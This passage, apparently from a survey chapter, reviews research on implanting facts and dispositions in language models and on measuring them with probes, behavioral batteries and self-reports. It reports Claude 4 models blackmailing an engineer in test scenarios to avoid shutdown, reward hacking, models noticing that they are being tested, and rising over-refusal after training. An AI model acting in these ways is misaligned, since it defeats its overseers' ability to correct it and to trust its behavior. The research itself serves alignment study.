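Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted facts, such as statements about whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact. The edit passed on a question only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Prompting and document finetuning passed this test for most facts other than the egregious ones.

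Prompting passed, which is strange given how easily prompted models abandoned the same facts. Perhaps the probe detects what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, which a persuasive prompt can change. Adding the notice about false finetuning lowered the probe's scores more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones, which fits this explanation.

For the adversarial probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The training data included implanted falsehoods labeled as false, so the probe could use any direction in the activations that distinguished them from true facts. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all five about events after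 the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

To see how the two probes can disagree, suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, one for how true a statement seems and one for how surprising the training documents made it sound.

| Statement | Activation | Standard probe: $h_1$ | Adversarial probe: $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true | $(1,\ 0)$ | $1$, true | $1$, true |
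| Ordinary false | $(-1,\ 0)$ | $-1$, false | $-1$, false |
| Implanted true | $(1,\ 0.2)$ | $1$, true | $0.6$, true |
| Implanted false | $(1,\ 1)$ | $1$, true | $-1$, false |

The standard probe didn't learn to use the second number, because ordinary statements don't differ on it. The adversarial probe did, but in this example it has detected surprise, and the model may not represent the implanted claim as false.

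Something like this probably happened in the real experiment. Slocum and colleagues broke the adversarial probe down into features and found some that respond to false statements, some to hypothetical scenarios, and some to things being normal or conventional. The generated documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. The researchers included implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't rely on traces of synthetic training alone, and without those facts it caught more of the falsehoods. Such traces are easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied five false facts of the same kind and found that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces but also affected how well the facts were implanted.

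Document training can also weaken a model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used it to give Qwen3-14B behaviors such as promoting itself or favoring animal welfare. The edited models gave a 53 percent probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real, up from 3 percent before the edit. The gap between real and made-up entities on linear probes shrank from 30.0 to 9.7 points. A masked tag like the one in *Believe It or Not* removed much of this damage but also weakened the intended behavior. If an edited model represents invented things in general as more real, a probe that classifies one implanted claim as true is weaker evidence about that claim. Probing a set of unrelated inventions before and after the edit would show how large the problem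 is.

Activations can also be tested for signs of disbelief without training a probe on true and false statements. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated middle-layer activations into the words they point toward and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" came up. They had trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a tag, so that the model would accept any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 percent. Words like "false" came up about as rarely for these facts as for true ones. However, the model still abandoned a new fact more easily under repeated objections than a model trained on documents about that single fact.

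Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. Scores rose again, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning where the fact came from. Training on a test of honesty would create the same problem, so developers have to keep some tests out of training.

### What carries over to dispositions

The test of generality carries over best to dispositions. The developer gives the model a task that calls for the edited trait without naming it. For an edit meant to make the model admit mistakes, the task could be a long spreadsheet job in which the model is likely to slip up, followed by a request for a summary. Failures are harder to interpret for dispositions than for facts. Hotter ovens wear out faster, so a model that ignores this has failed to use the cake fact, but a model that hides its spreadsheet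 errors may only have a narrower edit than the developer wanted.

The kind of training may also affect whether a change carries over to behavior. In *Believe It or Not*, documents about a fact changed what models did in practical tasks. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about contested topics, including factory farming and the gig economy, changed the sentiment a model expressed when asked directly, but not its behavior in downstream tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a downstream task. A developer who uses documents to instill a value therefore can't assume that a model will act on the value just because it speaks favorably of it.

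Tests of robustness need more adapting. In the debate test, the edited model is supposed to keep defending the implanted fact, but an edited disposition should sometimes yield. A model edited to be brief hasn't lost that disposition if it writes a long answer on request. The test should therefore challenge the model with bad reasons to abandon the disposition, such as flattery, impatience or a claim that its training was a mistake, and include some good reasons that should change its behavior. The critique test carries over even less well, because a model that often lies may still be good at spotting a dishonest passage.

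The pretense control also means something different for dispositions. A model that pretends to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F holds that belief only on the surface, but a model that plays an honest character in every situation is, for most purposes, honest. A tester needs to know which situations make it drop the role. Situations where honesty puts the model at a disadvantage, like the harm scenarios for facts, are a sensible place to look.

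The internal test is the hardest to carry over from facts to dispositions. Researchers can compare an implanted fact with thousands of ordinary facts in the same model, but a model whose honesty has been edited has no second, naturally acquired honesty to use for comparison. The natural alternative is to compare it with another model that acquired the trait in ordinary training, but differences between the two models' activations may then come from anything else in their training. This problem affects probes for traits and goals, which are discussed later.

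Nutter and colleagues built something close to such a comparison model. They trained an early version of Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI that favors animal welfare, then used 200,000 examples to teach it to follow instructions. They trained another copy on the same documents after the instruction training. On a 100-point scale for how clearly answers showed the trait, a control model without the documents scored 29, the early-trained model 46 and the late-trained model 66. But the late-trained model solved only 3 percent of a set of school math problems, against 92 percent for the early-trained model. Both models learned the trait from synthetic documents, so the comparison isolates the timing of the edit more than its naturalness. Still, it gives testers a target other than making the trait as strong as possible.

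### Depth and persistence are separate findings

Slocum and colleagues did not train their models further after editing them. In the closest experiment, they first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about document finetuning and then implanted the false facts, to test whether knowledge of the method would make it fail. The earlier training made no difference.

The paper's challenges all work through the prompt and leave the edited weights unchanged. A fact that withstands four turns of argument might still fade after brief fine-tuning on something else, and a shallow fact might survive because the new training happens not to affect it. Varied documents tie a fact to more of what the model knows, which could make the fact harder to remove, but this is a guess. The paper also lists normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what ought to be done, among the topics it does not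 cover. These results therefore don't show how deep an edited disposition is or whether it will last.

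## How can a disposition be measured across many situations?

A behavioral battery is a fixed set of varied tests that measure one disposition. The simplest score is a single rate, such as the share of tests in which the model asks before acting, but that rate depends on the mix of tests. Suppose a model asks for confirmation before 90 percent of risky file deletions and 30 percent of risky emails. It scores 78 percent on a battery of 80 deletions and 20 emails, and 42 percent on a battery of 20 deletions and 80 emails. A developer who tested the unedited model on the email-heavy battery and the edited model on the deletion-heavy one would measure a 36-point gain even if the edit had no effect.

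### Separating tendency from ability

A single rate also mixes what a model tends to do with what it can do. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, on 100 questions about French cooking. The model got 58 right. It sounded confident in 53 of those answers and in 38 of the 42 wrong ones. Its overall confidence rate of 91 percent would be appropriate for a model that was right 91 percent of the time, so the problem appears only when right and wrong answers are counted separately. Teaching this model more about cooking would make its confidence look better justified, even if its tendency to hedge didn't change.

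Researchers can keep ability out of the measurement by using questions that are easy apart from the trait. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* introduces 1,412 such items covering four traits: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. In one item, a journalist asks an economist how a new biomedical technology will affect financial markets. The economist can speculate confidently, admit ignorance and suggest a specialist, or talk about inflation instead. Options like the third are poor choices regardless of the trait, and including them lowers the score a model can get by guessing.

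### The ideal-band model, step by step

The same researchers proposed the measurement model described earlier, in which success depends on whether a language model's level of a trait, $\theta$, falls inside an interval set by the task. In their example for risk aversion, the language model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the $30 gamble is best. Higher values of $\theta$ mean more aversion to risk. A language model below about −3 tends to go for the $500, and one above about 1 tends to take the certain $10, so the interval runs from $b_l = -3$ to $b_u = 1$.

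GPT-4.1 set the limits for the items in the datasets, using a written rubric that describes each level from −3 to +3. It started at 0 and moved down one level at a time until it judged that a decision-maker at that level would no longer pick the best option. Then it did the same going up from 0.

With a slope of $a = 1$, the basic product of two logistic curves reaches only 0.78 in the middle of this interval, and it would reach only 0.39 for an interval from 0 to 1. A narrow interval should require a more exact level of the trait, but a model at exactly the right level should still succeed. The researchers therefore made the curves steeper for narrow intervals and divided by the value at the midpoint. With $r = (b_u - b_l)/2$, half the width of the interval, the full model is

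$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

In the example, $r = 2$, so $a' = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and the denominator is about 0.93.

| Level of risk aversion $\theta$ | Probability of choosing the $30 gamble |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.17 |

Suppose a developer wants to make a reckless model at −4 more careful. An edit that moves it to −1 fixes the problem, but one that moves it to 2 makes it too careful, so it does exactly as badly on this item as before.

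To tell these two cases apart, a tester needs items with different intervals. One item in the risk dataset offers guaranteed funding of $500, guaranteed funding of $400, or a 75.2 percent chance of $515. The $500 is best, and the interval runs from −1 to 3, so a timid model gets it right and a reckless one doesn't. The estimate of $\theta$ is the value that makes the whole pattern of successes ($y_i = 1$) and failures ($y_i = 0$) most probable, where $p_i(\theta)$ is the probability of success on item $i$:

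$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i(\theta) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i(\theta))\,\big]$$

The probability that a model fails the lottery item and passes the funding item is less than 0.01 at $\theta = -4$, 0.09 at 0 and 0.74 at 2, so the best estimate of $\theta$ for a model with these results is about 2. With hundreds of items instead of two, the estimate depends much less on the mix of items than a plain success rate does, because it accounts for how hard each item is to pass.

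To check the method, the researchers used system prompts to push twelve models to seven levels of each trait, from −3 to +3. In most cases, the estimates correlated with the prompted levels at 0.9 or more. However, when the prompt pushed OpenAI's o1 toward extreme prudence, the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, which is too uncertain to place the model on the scale at all. GPT-4o's risk aversion without a prompt was estimated at −1.34 with a standard error of only 0.02, but the fitted curve explained essentially none of its answers. A tester should therefore report how well the curve fits along with the estimate. The experiments show that the method can detect shifts caused by prompts, but they did not test it on models with edited weights.

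### Predicting behavior on other tasks

A measured trait is more useful if it helps predict what a model does elsewhere. The researchers tested this with 360 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict which questions it would get right. One used ratings of the abilities each question demands, and another also used the question's interval for ultracrepidarianism. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. Adding the interval raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.689 for models prompted to be neutral, and by similar amounts for models prompted to be too prudent or too bold.

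They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed around these traits. Intervals for three traits improved predictions by only 0.0015 when the classifiers had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks. The improvement was 0.019 when the classifiers had to predict results on a benchmark they had not seen, with gains for ten of twelve models. The larger gain on the harder test is encouraging, but it is still small. The classifiers also learned from the item annotations and did not carry an estimate of $\theta$ from one benchmark to the next, so the experiment supports the rubrics more directly than the idea that one number describes a model in every situation.

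### A larger battery

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the method from four traits to 28. They include risk aversion, need for power, the Big Five personality traits, altruism and values such as tradition. Each trait has a rubric with levels from −3 to +3 and between 48 and 420 items, 8,376 in total. GPT-4o wrote the items, using ten contexts per trait, many of them high-stakes, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. In an example for cooperativeness, a programmer can either use the team's existing login module or write a new one alone, which delays the project.

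GPT-5.1 then estimated each item's interval from the rubric without seeing the intended one. It matched both limits exactly for 30.5 percent of items and came within one level on both for 83.2 percent. Exact agreement was 62 percent for cooperativeness but only 6 percent for psychopathy. The items and ratings came from the same rubrics, so agreement shows that the materials are consistent but doesn't show that they measure the trait. The researchers have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's $\theta$. Honesty and brevity aren't among the 28 traits, so a developer editing either one would have to write and check a new rubric.

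### Asking the model about itself

A questionnaire is much easier to run than a battery of tests. After editing a model to be more cautious, a developer could ask how much it agrees with "I think before I act". In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers predict behavior. They gave twelve instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, and compared the answers with behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and could change its answer after a user disagreed. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

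Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction found in humans, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance.

The persona experiment is more directly relevant to edits. Han and colleagues prompted the models to play an agreeable character, using three different wordings, and tested which measurements could detect the prompt. It was easy to detect from the models' self-rated agreeableness, but their tendency to give in to the user's opinion, as agreeable people often do, showed it only weakly and inconsistently. A prompt for self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. An edit could likewise change a model's answers without reliably changing its behavior,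 especially if the training data describes the model's character, so a better questionnaire score after an edit may mean only that the model has learned to describe itself differently.

The questionnaires may have been too broad, since Big Five traits predict specific actions only weakly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked eleven models about the exact behavior in the task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, similar to the figure for people. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Sycophantic behavior also changed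 depending on whether the questions came first. Asking a model about its disposition can therefore alter the behavior a tester is about to measure, so the questions and the task belong in separate conversations.

Models' self-reports can be a poor guide to their behavior even when the questions are written for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits such as unrequested disclaimers and excessive refusals. Their answers were highly consistent but had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the same models' replies. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but raters found it far more guarded. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' reports about themselves predicted what was distinctive about their behavior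 no better than their guesses about a typical language model did.

Most of this evidence compares different models or prompts, but a developer wants to know whether one model's answers change when its weights do. The results on that question are more favorable. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful and then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round and less harmful after the second. But according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models without special training describe their learned behaviors only some of the time. A change in self-description is worth recording as an early sign that is easy to collect, but a developer still has to test the behavior.

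### When the gains disappear on rechecking

Behavioral scores can mislead as well. Sadasivan set out to train small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to feedback, and trained the first, Qwen3-0.6B, on 1,085 examples from a chain of larger models. Early tests showed a gain of 15.3 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 33.9 points on a test of how well the model handles uncertainty. Both gains disappeared when Sadasivan checked them before publishing.

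The programming result came from a limit on the length of answers. The original test cut off each answer at 512 tokens.

| HumanEval problems solved (percent) | Limit of 512 tokens | Limit of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 14.6 | 36.0 |
| Trained model | 29.9 | 28.0 |

With a longer limit, the unedited model solved more than twice as many problems, while the trained model did about as well as before. The paper attributes the false gain to the trained model's long reasoning, but from these figures, the short limit seems to have mainly hurt the unedited model.

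The uncertainty result was an artifact of the grading. The grader, another language model, got different instructions for the trained and unedited models, and it gave credit for the hedging phrases in the training data whether or not hedging was appropriate. With identical instructions and settings, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the unedited model 12.39.

The trained model also seemed to check its own work almost all the time. But when Sadasivan told each model that its first answer was wrong, the trained model found the right answer in 7.5 percent of cases and the unedited model in 10.5 percent. The trained model had learned to write phrases like "let me reconsider" without getting better at correcting its answers, so a test that counts such phrases would wrongly show an improvement.

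Larger models had related problems. Qwen3-1.7B's score on a programming test fell from 83.5 to 67.7 percent, and Sadasivan found that 89 percent of the training answers were essays, not code. Gemma 4 E2B lost some of its cooking knowledge even though the right answers were in its training data.

In a later experiment, a linear probe on Gemma's activations seemed able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.683 on the 100 prompts used to develop it. On 193 fresh prompts, its AUROC fell to 0.516, close to chance. The fresh prompts were also harder. Gemma answered 28.5 percent of them correctly, compared with 58 percent of the original prompts, so the probe may have failed partly because the questions had changed. Either way, the original score was a poor predictor of the probe's performance on new prompts. All the models had about 2.3 billion effective weights or fewer,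 so these failures are weak evidence about whether the same training would work on a large model.

### What a battery needs

A battery needs many different situations. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers per scenario from each of 25 models. Even in scenarios that split human opinion evenly, a model's answers recommended the same action more than 90 percent of the time on average, so asking about one scenario 20 times reveals little more than asking a few times. The situations should also come from several sources. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, combines generated scenarios, scenarios found by an automated auditing tool, and handwritten scenarios based on real incidents. At least some situations should come from a different generator than the training data, so that the model can't succeed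 by recognizing a familiar style.

The tests should also require the model to make choices that have consequences. Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with two opposing courses of action, and let the models answer in their own words. Models often agreed that people should think before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Recommending an action is still different from taking it, so tests of an honesty edit should include agent tasks in which the model has made a mistake, can hide it, and will lose something, such as a passing grade, by reporting it.

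The test should include some items where the trait makes no difference. If an edit meant to change risk aversion also changes the score on simple arithmetic, it has probably affected something else. These items differ from ones that require neutrality. A model can add two numbers at any level of risk aversion, so the interval of acceptable trait levels is unlimited, while an item that penalizes bias in either direction has a very narrow interval around 0. Both intervals have the same midpoint, so the ideal-band model needs two limits per item to distinguish them. The items in the 28-trait battery all have a limit on one side, so a tester would have to add items where the trait is irrelevant.

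The grader also needs testing. It should score the edited and unedited models under identical instructions without knowing which is which. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), the grader first checks whether a reply contains any evidence about the trait, and discards the reply if it doesn't. This avoids scoring irrelevant replies, but the tester should report how many of each model's replies were discarded, because an edit that makes a model evasive could otherwise look like an improvement. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared their grader's labels with their own on 100 replies and found no disagreements, though agreement is easier to reach when the grader only has to match each reply to one of two actions.

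Agreement among several language-model graders doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, since they may share a bias. In Contreras's study, the graders' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for human raters. For responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.53 with the graders' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models, that difference could be partly chance. But a developer who checked a questionnaire only against language-model graders would have concluded that it worked, and human ratings of 300 of the 2,500 replies were enough to cast doubt on that conclusion.

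## Does a trained-in disposition reach situations unlike its training data?

A model can become honest in chat and stay dishonest when it works with files and tools. Anthropic found a similar gap in its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training meant to make them harmless consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But in fictional scenarios where the Claude 4 models worked as agents and faced being shut down, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the rate for Claude Opus 4 at up to 96 percent.

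### Training on the test or on advice

Kutasov and colleagues looked for training data that would fix the problem. They measured success with three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, which was originally trained before Anthropic published the scenarios.

The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the test. Claude generated thousands of dilemmas like the test's honeypots, and the researchers kept only the transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new answers under an extra system prompt that told the model, among other things, to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and they deleted that prompt before training.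 The model resisted in these transcripts too, but it spent more effort on the ethics of its choice. Training on them brought the rate down to 3 percent.

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the model has to act. In one example, an engineer who protects a power grid from hackers asks how far to loosen a rule that requires human approval for drastic automated defenses. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

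| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens (millions) | Misbehavior on the honeypots (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas; the model resists | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas; the model resists and reasons about ethics | 30 | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on the honeypots. The researchers also ran a broader automated audit, kept out of training, that tests for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like the honeypots did not improve the audit results, but the model trained on advice had the best overall audit score for misaligned behavior.

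A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have had no reason to prefer the advice data, apart from its lower cost. A honeypot score is useful as a proxy for dangerous situations that nobody has tested. After a model has trained on thousands of near copies of the honeypots, a low score may only mean that it has learned how to respond to that kind of scenario. The problem may then remain in other situations, and the developer can no longer rely on the score to detect it.

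Anthropic's released models provide similar evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also trained on synthetic honeypots, so its perfect score on the blackmail test deserves little weight.

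The advice data were closer to the test than the change of format suggests. To generate them, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests. They then asked Claude for relevant principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. They also compared many versions of their datasets on the honeypots, which favors data that happen to suit those tests. The audit partly guards against this.

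Changing the setting achieved little by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. A model trained without that step misbehaved 19 percent of the time, only slightly less often than with no extra training.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation acts like the AI characters in its pretraining text, many of them from science fiction. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning to change what the model expects of AIs in general. Some documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that act in line with it. The stories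 did not focus on blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

The models in these experiments had received only light chat training afterward, so their blackmail rates started much higher. A large mix of documents and stories lowered the rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This is better evidence than the advice result that a trained-in disposition reaches unfamiliar situations, because the documents had so little in common with the test. The document training also took far more data. One set of over 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from above 60 percent to 25 percent.

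A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Among the document-trained models, those that recalled its contents better also blackmailed less, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models did more than memorize. But the models were trained on different amounts of data, and more documents could improve recall and behavior independently. What the models reported as Claude's beliefs also differed from what they reported as their own, even in Opus 4.5.

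Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents came first. A developer therefore can't predict how far a disposition will reach just by reading the training examples of good behavior.

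### Replacing 5 percent of the training data

OpenAI tested whether dispositions trained with reinforcement learning reach situations unlike the training data, using a closely matched model for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). A language model turned the descriptions into realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, the trained model has to plan a risky firmware update in stages.

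Two copies of a model then went through reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's standard data, while the other copy trained on the same data with 5 percent replaced by the trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model 0.607.

The more important comparison used 53 other evaluations on topics such as deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health advice. Some were public and some were OpenAI's own. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The model was also more resistant to prompts that assigned it a harmful persona.

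Two further runs tested whether the topics of the conversations explained the gains. One left out conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. The other used only health conversations, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points. One of those evaluations uses coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and the model's score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general misalignment test, the gain from 0.840 to 0.877 could easily be due to chance.

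The health-only run is strong evidence that a disposition can carry over to new subjects, but weaker evidence that training one disposition improves a different one, because honesty about a diagnosis and honesty about code may be the same trait in two settings. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies influence many kinds of behavior.

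### Checking other explanations

The trait-trained model might have improved just because it saw more difficult conversations. To test this, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved on seven, so the conversations alone don't explain the improvement. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having detailed criteria for each answer, since a general reward gives a model less specific guidance. Training the other model with detailed criteria for an unrelated quality, such as good prose, would have been a closer comparison.

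The run with the general reward also makes luck a less likely explanation. The reported error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so a gain in a single run could be luck. But all three runs with a trait reward improved, while the general-reward run stayed close to the baseline.

Refusals are a more serious concern, because a model that refuses more often will avoid many kinds of bad behavior without becoming more honest or fair. On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate was 13.2 percent for the baseline and 23.9 percent for the trait-trained model. It rose most on a test of users' emotional reliance on the model, from 7 to 40 percent. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, which is still low, but a developer should count the rise as a possible sign that the training went too far.

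To see how much refusals mattered, the researchers compared the two models only on prompts that neither refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 measured traits it was trained on.

| Prompts that neither model refused | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 7 evaluations of the trained traits | 0.199 |
| 13 other evaluations | 0.061 |
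| Of these: coding tasks with no honest solution | 0.218 |
| Of these: anti-scheming | 0.002 |
| Of these: deception in written reasoning | −0.003 |

Refusals therefore don't explain all of the improvement, but the gain outside the trained traits is much smaller than the headline 0.110, and it disappears on the last two tests in the table.

The model might also have become better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, so the gains extend beyond artificial prompts. But the average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. Real prompts may leave less room for improvement, or the artificial tests may exaggerate the effect.

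Test scores can be informative even when they don't match behavior in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what a test is meant to check. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But those that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such a test may therefore show which of two models behaves better, but not how often either will misbehave.

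Finally, the researchers checked whether the training had made the model less capable. Its scores rose instead, from 71.5 to 76.2 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4 to 30.5 percent on a set of software engineering tasks. A more capable model will also make fewer medical and factual errors, so some of the gains on the medical and factual evaluations may reflect ability more than disposition.

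### Do the evaluations measure one disposition?

If all these evaluations measured a single disposition, a model that did well on one should usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this using the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they ranked the models on both and calculated Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between the two rankings. $\rho$ is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

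The average correlation over all 528 pairs was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the models 10,000 times, 95 percent of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the relationship is very weak, with one ranking accounting for only about 1 percent of the variation in the other ($0.107^2 \approx 0.011$).

Individual pairs of tests also varied widely around the average. Two tests of whether a model notices that it lacks the information to answer were strongly correlated, but two tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, were not.

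The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They first rescaled the evaluations so that each had the same variance. If one disposition fully determined every score, this combination would explain all of the variance, but it explained 28.2 percent. With only 13 models, some combination will always seem important by chance. Shuffled scores gave between 15.3 and 20.8 percent, so the real result was only about 7 points above the top of that range.

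General ability accounts for part of the pattern. After the researchers removed the part of each score that tracked performance in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, while the first component still explained 28.8 percent of the variance. They also used the component to predict how the models would rank on an evaluation left out of the calculation. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after the adjustment for ability.

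These figures suggest that the evaluations overlap somewhat but mostly measure different things. Even the overlap may not reflect a disposition, because all 13 models came from one company, which may have worked on honesty, sycophancy and health advice separately and improved all of them in its newer models. For the same reason, 44 better scores out of 53 should not count as 44 confirmations that one trait changed. A developer would learn more from separate results for honesty, reward hacking and other behaviors than from one average.

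The training experiment is a different kind of evidence, because it changed one part of the training and many scores moved together. The traits may be linked inside the model, or the 15 traits may just cover most of what the evaluations test. Training a model on truthfulness alone and then measuring the other 14 traits would help tell these explanations apart.

### Are broad changes the exception?

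Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which has helped investigate recent incidents involving Claude, including attacks on real computer systems.

Lindsey's remark is a general assessment in a post about research priorities, so it can't be checked against data as the two experiments can. But it is more recent and comes from a team that examines how models fail in practice. It also doesn't contradict the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found narrow effects too when they trained on close copies of the test, and they got their best results after trying many datasets. Both papers show that a well-designed intervention can reach unfamiliar situations, but not that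 a typical one will. A developer with a new disposition edit should therefore assume that its effect is narrow until tests in very different situations suggest otherwise.

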